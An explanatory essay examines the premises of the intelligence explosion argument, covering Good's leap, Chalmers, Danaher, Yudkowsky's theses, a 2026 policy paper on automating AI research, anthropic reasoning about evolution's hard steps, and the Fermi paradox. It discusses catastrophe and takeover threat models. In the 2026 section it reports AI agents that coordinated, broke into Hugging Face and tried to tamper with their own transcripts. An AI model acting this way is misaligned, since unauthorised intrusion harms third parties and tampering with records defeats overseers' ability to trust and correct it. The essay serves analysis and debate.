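# The Premises of the Intelligence Explosion Argument: Anthropic Evidence, Self-Improvement and Values

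## The argument and the six premises it needs

An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), with years of progress arriving in months or less because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, as does the argument that an explosion will follow once machines can design better machines than people can. The explosion conclusion is that machines will soon far surpass people. Many writers add the catastrophe conclusion, that this will by default be disastrous for people. The two conclusions need different support, so it helps to keep them separate.

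### Good's leap

Most discussions start from a passage that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Everything else in the argument depends on this step. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, had already taken the same step, with "clearly" in place of "unquestionably".

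Everything before "unquestionably" is nearly true by definition. If people built the machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can design something better than itself. An explosion also requires that each new machine can do the same for its own successor, and that the gains do not shrink too fast. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a long philosophical analysis of Good's argument, gives the example of gains that halve with each generation: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. Every machine in that line is better than its maker, but none is ever as much as 22 percent better than the starting point. Good also does not say how long each step takes. A machine that needs fifty years to design its successor has the ability he describes, but nobody would call the result an explosion.

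Good did not think an explosion had to end badly. In 1959 he thought both utopia and extermination were possible, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The 1965 passage ends with a condition that most quotations leave out, as an article at Gizmodo points out. The ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good begins the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

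### Three later versions

Chalmers broke the leap into steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, and each carries the proviso "absent defeaters":

1. Machines will reach the level of AI before long.
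2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. The step from AI+ to AI++ will also come soon after.

It follows, with the same proviso, that AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is looser than most believers in an explosion would want. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. The definition is narrower than "whatever prevents an explosion" because that broader definition would make the argument empty. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

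He defends the first premise with two arguments, from the possibility of emulating a brain and from evolution. For the second premise, he points out that most ways of building an AI, including machine learning, can still be improved once they work. Biological reproduction is an exception, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. He rests the third premise, Good's leap, on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

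Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, which rises if G rises far enough. The link from G to H is easy to miss in Good's version because Good defines the machine as having every intellectual ability from the start. A real system might become a superb programmer but remain a poor strategist. Chalmers declines to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad, so his argument supports only the explosion conclusion.

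In *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, Danaher (2012) takes the argument from there to disaster, reducing the debate to three theses. The Explosion Thesis is that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The Unfriendliness Thesis is that any AI+ or AI++ will very probably have goals opposed to human ones, or act against human goals. The Inevitability Thesis is that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+. These theses lead to catastrophe only with a further premise about power. On Danaher's strong reading of the Inevitability Thesis, the unfriendly AI+ will also be able to achieve its goals, while on the weaker reading, people can keep a very intelligent machine contained. One popular argument for the Unfriendliness Thesis is that the space of possible minds is vast and most of it is hostile to human values. Danaher calls this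 argument flawed as it stands because it treats every possible mind as equally likely to come about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further into the goals themselves in 2013. His list, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, runs as follows:

- Intelligence explosion: a smart enough AI can quickly earn large cognitive returns and reinvest them, by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and it reaches very high intelligence before the quick gains run out.
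- Orthogonality: almost any set of preferences can go together with great intelligence.
- Convergent instrumental goals: most final goals call for some of the same means. A galaxy of happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does a galaxy of paperclips.
- Complexity of value: even an idealised description of what people want is very long, so a goal chosen at random would miss it.
- Fragility of value: an AI with goals that are 90 percent right need not deliver 90 percent of the value. An alien species with nearly all human values but little capacity for boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever, with slightly different pixel colours.

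Under the third thesis, an AI could cause disaster without hating people or being controlled by bad ones, because even an indifferent AI would have a use for the atoms people are made of. Yudkowsky draws two lemmas from the list. The first is that a final goal put together from good-sounding ideas will end badly, so builders would have to get the AI to work out what people would want on reflection. The second is that a safe AI is harder to build than one that merely sets off an intelligence explosion, because the safe AI's goals must survive perhaps a billion rounds of self-modification, while a sloppier system could set off an explosion without keeping any goal fixed. The second lemma makes the problem a race that the careful project has to win. MIRI gives no reason to expect the "sufficiently smart AI" with which the first thesis begins.

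### The six premises

Between them these versions call for six premises.

- P1, feasibility: people can build machines of at least human ability.
- P2, the accelerating loop: these machines improve their successors, with returns high enough for progress to accelerate.
- P3, breadth: the gain spreads from AI research to abilities that confer power.
- P4, instrumental convergence: agents with most final goals seek similar means, such as resources and their own continued operation.
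- P5, unsuitable goals: the final goals that such a system ends up with are by default not good for people.
- P6, no adequate target in time: nobody has an adequate statement of what people want ready by the time it matters.

P1 to P3 imply that an intelligence explosion will occur, provided no defeater prevents it. Without breadth, the self-improvement loop would produce machines that are very good at AI research but perhaps little else.

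The argument needs all six premises to reach its conclusion of catastrophe. If instrumental convergence were false, a powerful AI with strange goals might pursue them and leave people and their resources alone. If advanced systems had good goals by default, their pursuit of resources would serve people. If an adequate statement of human wishes were ready, builders could at least try to replace the default goals with better ones, though they would still have to get the machine to adopt them. However, Danaher notes that many of the bad consequences would follow from AI+ alone, without an explosion, though they might be less severe. In the six-premise argument, the explosion matters for the catastrophe largely because it removes the time in which people could notice and correct a mistake.

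Anthropic reasoning, which is unrelated to the company Anthropic, takes into account that evidence can exist only where someone exists to collect it. It bears on the list at two points. The first is the support for feasibility. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges the reply that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Humans are badly placed to judge that reply, because on a planet without that luck, nobody would exist to ask the question. The second point is a check on the conclusions. If explosions were common in the universe and the resulting machines spread, people might expect to see traces of them, which raises the question of what the absence of such traces implies.

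### How the argument stands in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presented the argument to policymakers in September 2026. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. In *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) also highlights OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic.

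They start from AI research and development (R&D), part of which AI systems already do, rather than from a machine that surpasses people at everything. As AI systems get better at this work, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems and so grows again. The authors estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and a model uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That comes to the equivalent of twenty million researchers, and the authors allow a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that the systems have expert-level research skills and cost no more to run than today's.

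Several frictions work against an explosion. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. The authors quantify the first friction with r, the returns to research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1. They take central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from work by Ho and Whitfill, and calculate that at such values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. However, in two of the three research fields behind those estimates, the 90 percent range also includes values below 1. The authors find a coherent path to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence, but they say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached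 the necessary threshold.

Not everyone sees this as the beginning of Good's loop. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that other observers consider human researchers' use of AI tools about as significant as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues grant that older technologies also had feedback loops, since better chips run better chip-design software. They argue that AI may be different because it takes over a growing share of research tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

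Most of their evidence therefore concerns the accelerating loop (P2). They state feasibility (P1) in a narrower form, forecasting that AI systems will do most or possibly all AI R&D within a few years. They state the breadth premise (P3) but add that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it does so generally, and that even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. They don't argue for instrumental convergence (P4) or discuss whether anyone could write down what people want (P6).

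They address unsuitable goals (P5) by warning that misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended, could corrupt the development of their successors. They also describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This is good evidence that current agents can go well outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence about the final goals of a far more capable system.

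The authors don't need these premises because they claim only that an explosion could end in catastrophe, not that it would by default. Some of the dangers they describe also don't require a misaligned AI. AI might speed up the design of viruses more than the manufacture and delivery of vaccines, and a government could use a perfectly obedient AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Their proposals include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads, both of which are attempts to have what Chalmers calls a defeater ready.

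### What counts as an explosion

Part of the disagreement in this literature arises because writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Danaher's Explosion Thesis doesn't specify a speed, so a chain of ever better machines that took two centuries would satisfy it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* requires the feedback loop to make AI progress very fast, whether the loop runs through software alone or through other parts of AI development. Chan and colleagues require years of progress to be compressed into months or less. They focus on the software route and leave a precise way of telling when an explosion is under way to future work. A much stricter definition is singular growth, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality.

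Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die out. A report that a company has begun recursive self-improvement can therefore be true even if no explosion is near. He also notes that recent economic models often measure AI's efficiency but not its intelligence. When efficiency doubles in such a model, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, but the researchers are no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Anyone who cites these models in support of AI++ still has to explain how more researchers would produce a more intelligent AI.

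## Evolution as evidence that machine intelligence is possible

Until recently, defenders of the feasibility premise (P1) had no machine to cite as evidence, so they cited evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. Chalmers argues that engineers should produce it much faster because they have the foresight that evolution lacked. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people flew.

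The human brain is a physical object that thinks, so physical objects can think, however much luck went into the brain's history. But P1 also requires that designs for intelligence be within reach of human engineers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two arguments for this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* In the argument from problem difficulty, a blind search found intelligence, so working designs can't be very rare, and clever engineers will find one too. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, the engineers don't need to be especially clever, because they can simulate variation and selection on very fast computers until something intelligent evolves.

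Both versions assume that human intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers can solve whatever evolution could solve without great luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this second assumption has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and that a person who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need evolution at all. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, provide some outside support by listing fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. He therefore treats a problem's difficulty for evolution as an upper bound on its difficulty for people, though this bound is useful only if we know how hard the problem was for evolution.

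### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that four billion years of evolution usually produces it, because people could not have lived on a planet where it never evolved. They were bound to find it in their own past, whether it arises on most planets with life or, in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, on one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because someone had to exist to collect it. Shulman does accept sonar's evolution on Earth as evidence that evolution usually produces it, because people could have lived on a planet without bats or dolphins. If sonar were very hard to evolve, they would probably not see any.

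Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself among, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers. In practice, this means you multiply the prior probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation looks just like yours, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

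Suppose you give equal prior probability to two hypotheses. On the easy one, intelligence arises on 1 in 1,000 suitable planets, and on the hard one, on 1 in 10^12. Suppose also that there are 10^20 suitable planets, all civilisations are the same size, and your reference class is their members. There are then about 10^17 civilisations if the easy hypothesis is true and about 10^8 if the hard one is. Under SSA, the odds stay even, because every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet whichever hypothesis is true. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis gains in proportion to its larger population, so the odds become 10^9 to 1 in its favour.

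The objection from selection effects has its full force only if the universe is big enough for intelligence to turn up somewhere even when it is hard. With only 10^9 suitable planets, the easy world has about a million civilisations, while the hard world has an expected 0.001, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing anyone at all. Since you do exist, even SSA then favours the easy hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1, while SIA still favours it by 10^9 to 1. But many cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite or enormously larger than the part we can see, so the objection's dependence on size doesn't rescue the evolutionary argument.

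Both assumptions have problems. SSA gives different answers for different reference classes, and there is no agreed way to choose one. It also leads to the doomsday argument, a much-disputed inference that humanity's future will be short. Under SIA the choice of reference class doesn't matter, because a larger class gains exactly as much from having more members as it loses from making your own observations rarer within it. But SIA favours hypotheses with more observers so strongly that the number of observers can outweigh almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if ordinary evidence favoured their extreme hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. And if you initially give any positive probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes this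 certain.

SIA favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves easily, but not the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually arose soon after a planet formed, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth. Shulman and Bostrom also consider that advanced civilisations might run vast numbers of simulated observers. A few civilisations could then fill the universe with observers nearly as well as many could, so SIA would allow intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. It would still rule out extreme rarity, almost regardless of what biologists discover. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to look at the biological record, which SSA offers a way to interpret.

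### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, sonar is ordinary evidence. If you thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 percent of inhabited planets or on all of them, seeing it on Earth should move you to 100 to 1 in favour of all of them. The same reasoning applies to anything that evolved outside the human line of descent, or more than once, because the selection effect guarantees only that human ancestors had whatever human intelligence requires.

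Evolution got from very simple nervous systems to complex learning several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop large central nervous systems, with memory, visual communication and the use of tools. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Some researchers consider elephants comparable to the non-human great apes in intelligence. These repeated developments make it less likely that getting from simple nervous systems to complex learning required extraordinary luck.

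This evidence does not, however, rule out luck early or late in the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once. The lucky step may have been the neuron, or some obscure genetic mechanism that large brains later required. Eyes also depend on a shared inheritance. They developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use proteins called opsins that were already present in the common ancestor. Luck may also have come later, between crow-level and human-level intelligence, since no animal outside the human line has reached the human level. Crow intelligence may also not scale, just as the algorithms that beat people at chess don't extend easily to other tasks.

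The first species to become intelligent may well take over the niche and drive its competitors to extinction, as humans did with all other hominids. A civilisation should therefore expect to find itself without equals whether or not the last stretch is easy, so the absence of a second intelligent species does not show that the last stretch is hard.

Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve once there are worm-like animals, there may be a hard step between clever animals and people, or the common ancestor may have had a brain architecture that was unusually easy to extend. The second possibility should worry engineers most. They can study and dissect animal nervous systems, so if evolution got lucky with the neuron, they can partly copy the result. But if the hard part is the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, studying a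 chimpanzee's brain won't help them much.

### Hard steps

The dates of the main events in evolution provide a further check. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the total time the Sun will keep the planet habitable. The first depends on biology and the second on stellar physics, so there is no obvious reason why they should match. If evolution typically needed much less time than the Sun allows, people should find themselves on a younger planet. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far more time than the Sun allows.

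His model has a number n of hard steps, which have to happen in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than the habitable period T. On most planets not even the first one happens. On the rare planets where all n do happen in time, the expected date of step number m is

m × T/(n + 1).

A very improbable event is about equally likely in any million years of the habitable period. Among planets that completed every step, the dates of the n steps are therefore spread like n points placed at random on a line of length T. These points divide the line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the last piece is the time that remains after intelligence appears.

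On planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps take about the same time even when their difficulty differs greatly. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the three hardest locks each take about 15 to 20 minutes on average. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average.

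The formula allows an estimate of n. Intelligence should arrive, on average, after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period, a result Carter derives again in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). He originally took the habitable period to be ten billion years. Humans appeared about halfway through, so he allowed for only one or two hard steps. Later climate models predicted that Earth would remain habitable for only about another billion years, which puts humans about four-fifths of the way through and makes four the best fit. Watson (2008) also settled on about four, and Carter's revised figure was five or six. Larger numbers fit increasingly poorly because the chance of completing all the steps within the first four-fifths of the period is 0.8^n. For seven steps, that chance is 21 percent, the figure Hanson found. For a hundred, it is about two in ten billion.

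The timing of evolution on Earth mostly supports the possibility of machine intelligence. It rules out hundreds of hard steps, meaning improbable evolutionary changes, and makes a cluster of them in recent times very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If so, engineers who could match an ape's brain would not need a long series of improbable discoveries to match a human's. But the timing suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, since otherwise it should have appeared much earlier in Earth's habitable period.

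But the model gives only the number of steps, not their difficulty. Four steps with average waiting times of twenty billion years would leave the same record as four with average waiting times of 10^100 years. If even one step between apes and people were as hard as the latter, the argument from evolution would fail.

The inference about recent times is also weaker than it seems. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add the possibility of disasters that undo earlier steps. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present, so the growing complexity of the past 500 million years could include steps that earlier work overlooked. Shulman and Bostrom had considered a similar objection and replied that a longer history also gives the hard steps more chances to happen, which greatly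 weakens the effect at plausible rates of disaster. Their limit of one recent step is still reasonable, but it depends on how often disasters struck and what they destroyed.

### Were there any hard steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were, whereas they fixed the list of steps and estimated how hard each one was. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells of plants and animals), sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. They assumed almost nothing about the average waiting time for each transition, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude between 10^-14 and 10^10 billion years. Then they updated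 on the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all the transitions happened in time.

In a version with three transitions (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the starting assumptions gave a 27 percent probability that intelligence had better than a 1 percent chance of evolving while Earth stays habitable. Accounting for the dates of the transitions reduced that probability to 0.2 percent, and gave a probability of about 94 percent that the chance was less than one in 10^12.

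The fossil dates make fast rates implausible, because steps that usually take a few million years would not have taken a billion. But as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, the dates can't distinguish slow rates from astronomically slow ones, so their prior determines how much weight the astronomically slow rates get. If they had capped each average waiting time at about 40 billion years, 10 percent of the weight would have gone to rates that give intelligence more than a 10 percent chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unrealistic, because a transition might depend on a particular combination of many rare events. This is a fair reason to include very long waiting times, but it does little to support the exact figures.

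SIA reverses the result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who admit this and set SIA aside because of its strange implications. They note, for example, that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has a gigantic number of copies on "other planes", because that theory implies so many observers.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They argue that the early Earth could not support complex life, and that some key intermediate steps, such as eukaryotic cells and multicellular animals, had to wait until slow geological and biological processes had changed the environment. On this view, people appeared late because the planet became suitable for them late, and no improbable event is needed to explain the delay. This challenges Carter's assumption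 that the time evolution takes is unrelated to the Sun's lifetime.

Mills and colleagues also need to explain why the candidate steps seem to have happened only once. One possibility is that the steps happened several times and the other lineages died out without leaving a recognisable trace. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration, describes another possibility from their work, in which the first creatures with a powerful new trait change the environment so quickly that no other lineage has time to develop it. Either way, an event that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable. Mills and colleagues claim to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

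In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objects that an account of this kind leaves the rhythm of evolution unexplained. The main transitions are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict this pattern, which he says looks like a remarkable coincidence without them. The strength of the objection depends on which events count as main transitions, and researchers have proposed quite different lists, from two events to ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the idea that intelligence had to wait for oxygen. Faster rates became more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the weight still went to rates that give intelligence less than one chance in 10^12. However, the test used the same kind of prior, so it doesn't address objections to that prior.

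The two views can be combined. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds periods to Carter's model during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If these delays add up to D, the expected date of the last step becomes

(n × T + D)/(n + 1).

With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's candidates for the early steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, most probably, the eukaryotic cell. He thinks the alternative without hard steps is also defensible, and that studying the atmospheres of distant planets could help decide between the two views. If those atmospheres contain oxygen together with traces of gases such as methane, complex biospheres are probably not so rare.

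This dispute matters less for the feasibility of AI than the papers' titles suggest. Engineers can build computers without reinventing photosynthesis or the eukaryotic cell, so AI could be feasible even if intelligent life is rare because those steps are improbable. The step that matters most for AI is the last one, the origin of *Homo sapiens*, which is on all eight published lists of candidate hard steps that Mills and colleagues compared. Watson also considers it unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. The evolutionary argument for P1 regains most of its force if Mills and colleagues are right that no step was hard, but if Watson is right, the last step may still have been a fluke.

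### The computation needed to repeat evolution

In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers can get by without understanding intelligence, as long as they have enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much. They leave out everything before nervous systems, since a computer running on electricity doesn't need to evolve a metabolism. They start the count with insects, which dominate the biomass of land animals. About 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each come to 10^24 neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 floating-point operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. (The bottom figure seems too low, since the inputs they list multiply out to about 10^34.)

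The most powerful supercomputer in 2012 managed 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Hardware has improved since then, but not by fifteen orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. An engineer would need much less computation than evolution did, because much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and selection often favours a brain that uses less energy over a more intelligent one. The savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom see no good way to choose between these figures. They doubt that the savings are big enough for the argument to work.

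Some forecasters use estimates of evolution's total computation more modestly, as an upper limit on the computation that human-level AI could require. They reason that developers could repeat what evolution did if no cleverer method works. Most of these estimates ignore the selection effect. They cover only Earth's history, and we observe Earth because evolution produced intelligent life here. If evolution needs 10^12 planets on average to do that, reliably repeating it would take 10^12 times as much computation, so the total for Earth is not an upper limit.

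The size of the correction forecasters need depends on whether they accept SSA or SIA, and on the animal record. The correction is small under SIA but could in principle be huge under SSA. Even under SSA, only luck after the simulation's starting point counts, and the evidence from octopuses and crows makes great luck unlikely for much of that period. Luck may still have played a large part in the last step to humans, and in the first nervous systems if the simulation has to evolve those too. A forecaster who treats evolution's total computation as a safe upper bound is assuming that luck played little part in either.

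### What hominid brains imply about returns

Evolution is also used as evidence about the accelerating loop (P2). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what returns a mind gets from investing in cognition when it can reinvest the gains in making itself smarter. He proposes that each side write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence can count against it. His own evidence includes the growth of hominid brains, which roughly tripled in size over a few million years.

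A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so natural selection enlarges it only while the added benefit to reproduction outweighs these drawbacks. If nothing else changes, growth should stop once the two balance. Hominid brains kept growing, so Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of additional brain was rising, presumably because better algorithms allowed each addition to do more. He warns against treating the fossils as a direct measure of how much intelligence a given amount of brain provides. If better algorithms have the same effect in machines, improvements in an AI's design could raise the value of the next improvements.

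The evidence from evolution has problems even without any selection effect. A richer diet could have made the brain's energy needs easier to meet, allowing brains to grow without any improvement in their wiring. Competition within the group could have made a little extra intelligence very valuable for reproduction, even if it added little to anyone's ability to solve problems. Returns in fitness are therefore different from returns in cognitive ability, which are the only ones that matter to an AI developer.

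Because of the selection effect, hominid history also can't show that rising returns to larger brains are typical. Any species that studies its own evolution must descend from a lineage in which larger brains stayed beneficial long enough for that study to become possible. Suppose that in 999 out of 1,000 lineages of clever animals, the returns fall early and brain growth stops. Everyone who studies their own evolution will belong to the remaining lineage and will find rising returns in their past.

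If Shulman and Bostrom are right that the last six million years contain at most one hard step, the bias could account for one lucky change, such as the beginnings of language, but probably not a series of them. Ordinary evolution following that change would then account for the rest of the growth. This would still matter to AI developers, because the high returns would exist even if evolution needed luck to reach them, and developers may find another way to reach them.

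Hominid evolution is also no guide to what happens above the human level. Because of the selection effect, we could only find ourselves in a lineage that got as far as people, and the record stops there. The returns beyond that point matter most for an intelligence explosion, and the best evidence about them comes from AI research.

### How much feasibility still depends on evolution

Shulman separates two kinds of evidence about when AI will arrive: how good people are at solving AI problems, and how many hard problems there are to solve. Evolution is evidence of the second kind. When he and Bostrom wrote, software was already superhuman in many narrow fields, but no software had the breadth of a person, so any argument that machine intelligence was feasible had to rely heavily on evolution. As of 2026, AI systems can write software and do part of AI research.

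This newer evidence, like the evidence from sonar, avoids a problem with the evidence from human evolution. People would exist whether or not language models worked, so their existence did not guarantee that they would see the models succeed. Followers of both SSA and SIA can therefore take that success at face value without first settling on a reference class.

The success also bears on the possibility that should worry engineers most, that there was a hard step between clever animals and people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that this step could have been language with a hierarchical structure, which might have needed a rare combination of genes. Machines now handle such language well. A fair objection is that they learned it from an enormous amount of human writing, so their builders used the result of the hard step without having to repeat it. But P1 requires only that people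 can build machines of human ability, and people can use that writing to do so. The objection matters more for machines that surpass people, because human writing might be a poorer guide to abilities that no human has.

P1 requires at least human ability, and today's systems may still fall short of that in some respects. Defenders of P1 can extrapolate from progress so far, and evolution supports them in two ways. The human brain shows that no law of physics rules out human-level intelligence, whatever one's view of selection effects. The timing evidence makes it unlikely that intelligence requires a long series of separate, improbable discoveries, though it can't exclude a single very difficult one. Evolution doesn't show when machines will reach human ability, because engineers don't work at its pace, so anyone who expects this within a few years has to argue for it from the record of AI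 research.

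## What the absence of visible alien civilisations implies

If intelligence explosions are common in the universe, some should have happened long before people existed. Many stars in the Milky Way are billions of years older than the Sun, so a superhuman AI that wanted matter and energy would have had plenty of time to spread. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) report that most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years. They also cite a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. Searches for alien radio signals have found nothing either.

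The great filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming a lasting, visible civilisation. It may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilisations like ours hardly ever spread through space.

The number of alien expansions we should expect to see depends on three quantities. Let M be the number of civilisations that reached our level early enough for us to see what became of them, E the share of them that had an intelligence explosion, and V the share of those explosions whose products spread visibly. We should then expect to see M × E × V expansions, and if they happen independently, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−M × E × V). With a thousand civilisations, explosions in a tenth of them and visible spread in half of those, we should expect fifty expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 in 10^22.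 Since we see none, at least one of the three numbers must be small. Either intelligence is rare, explosions are rare, or their products don't spread visibly. This evidence limits only the product of the three numbers, so it can't show which of them is small.

### A hostile AI would be visible too

An AI that destroys its makers and then expands would not explain the absence of visible alien civilisations, because it would be just as visible as the civilisation it replaced. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI) quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The post concludes that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think that an expanding AI is the main threat. Anyone confident that it is the main threat should therefore think that few civilisations ever got as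 far as ours.

The absence of visible alien civilisations is almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe. An AI that served its makers would also have uses for matter and energy, so its galaxy might look much like one run by an AI that had killed them. The absence is therefore about equally strong evidence against either kind of AI having arisen.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, nevertheless proposes that AI is the filter. AI advances much faster than space travel, so he expects civilisations to develop superhuman AI while they still live on a single planet, where one disaster can end them. He infers that a civilisation broadcasts by radio for only 100 to 200 years. He estimates how many are broadcasting in our galaxy at any one time with the Drake equation, which multiplies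 the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life and so on) and by L, the number of years a civilisation broadcasts. With optimistic values for the fractions, the answer is 0.01 × L, or one or two civilisations.

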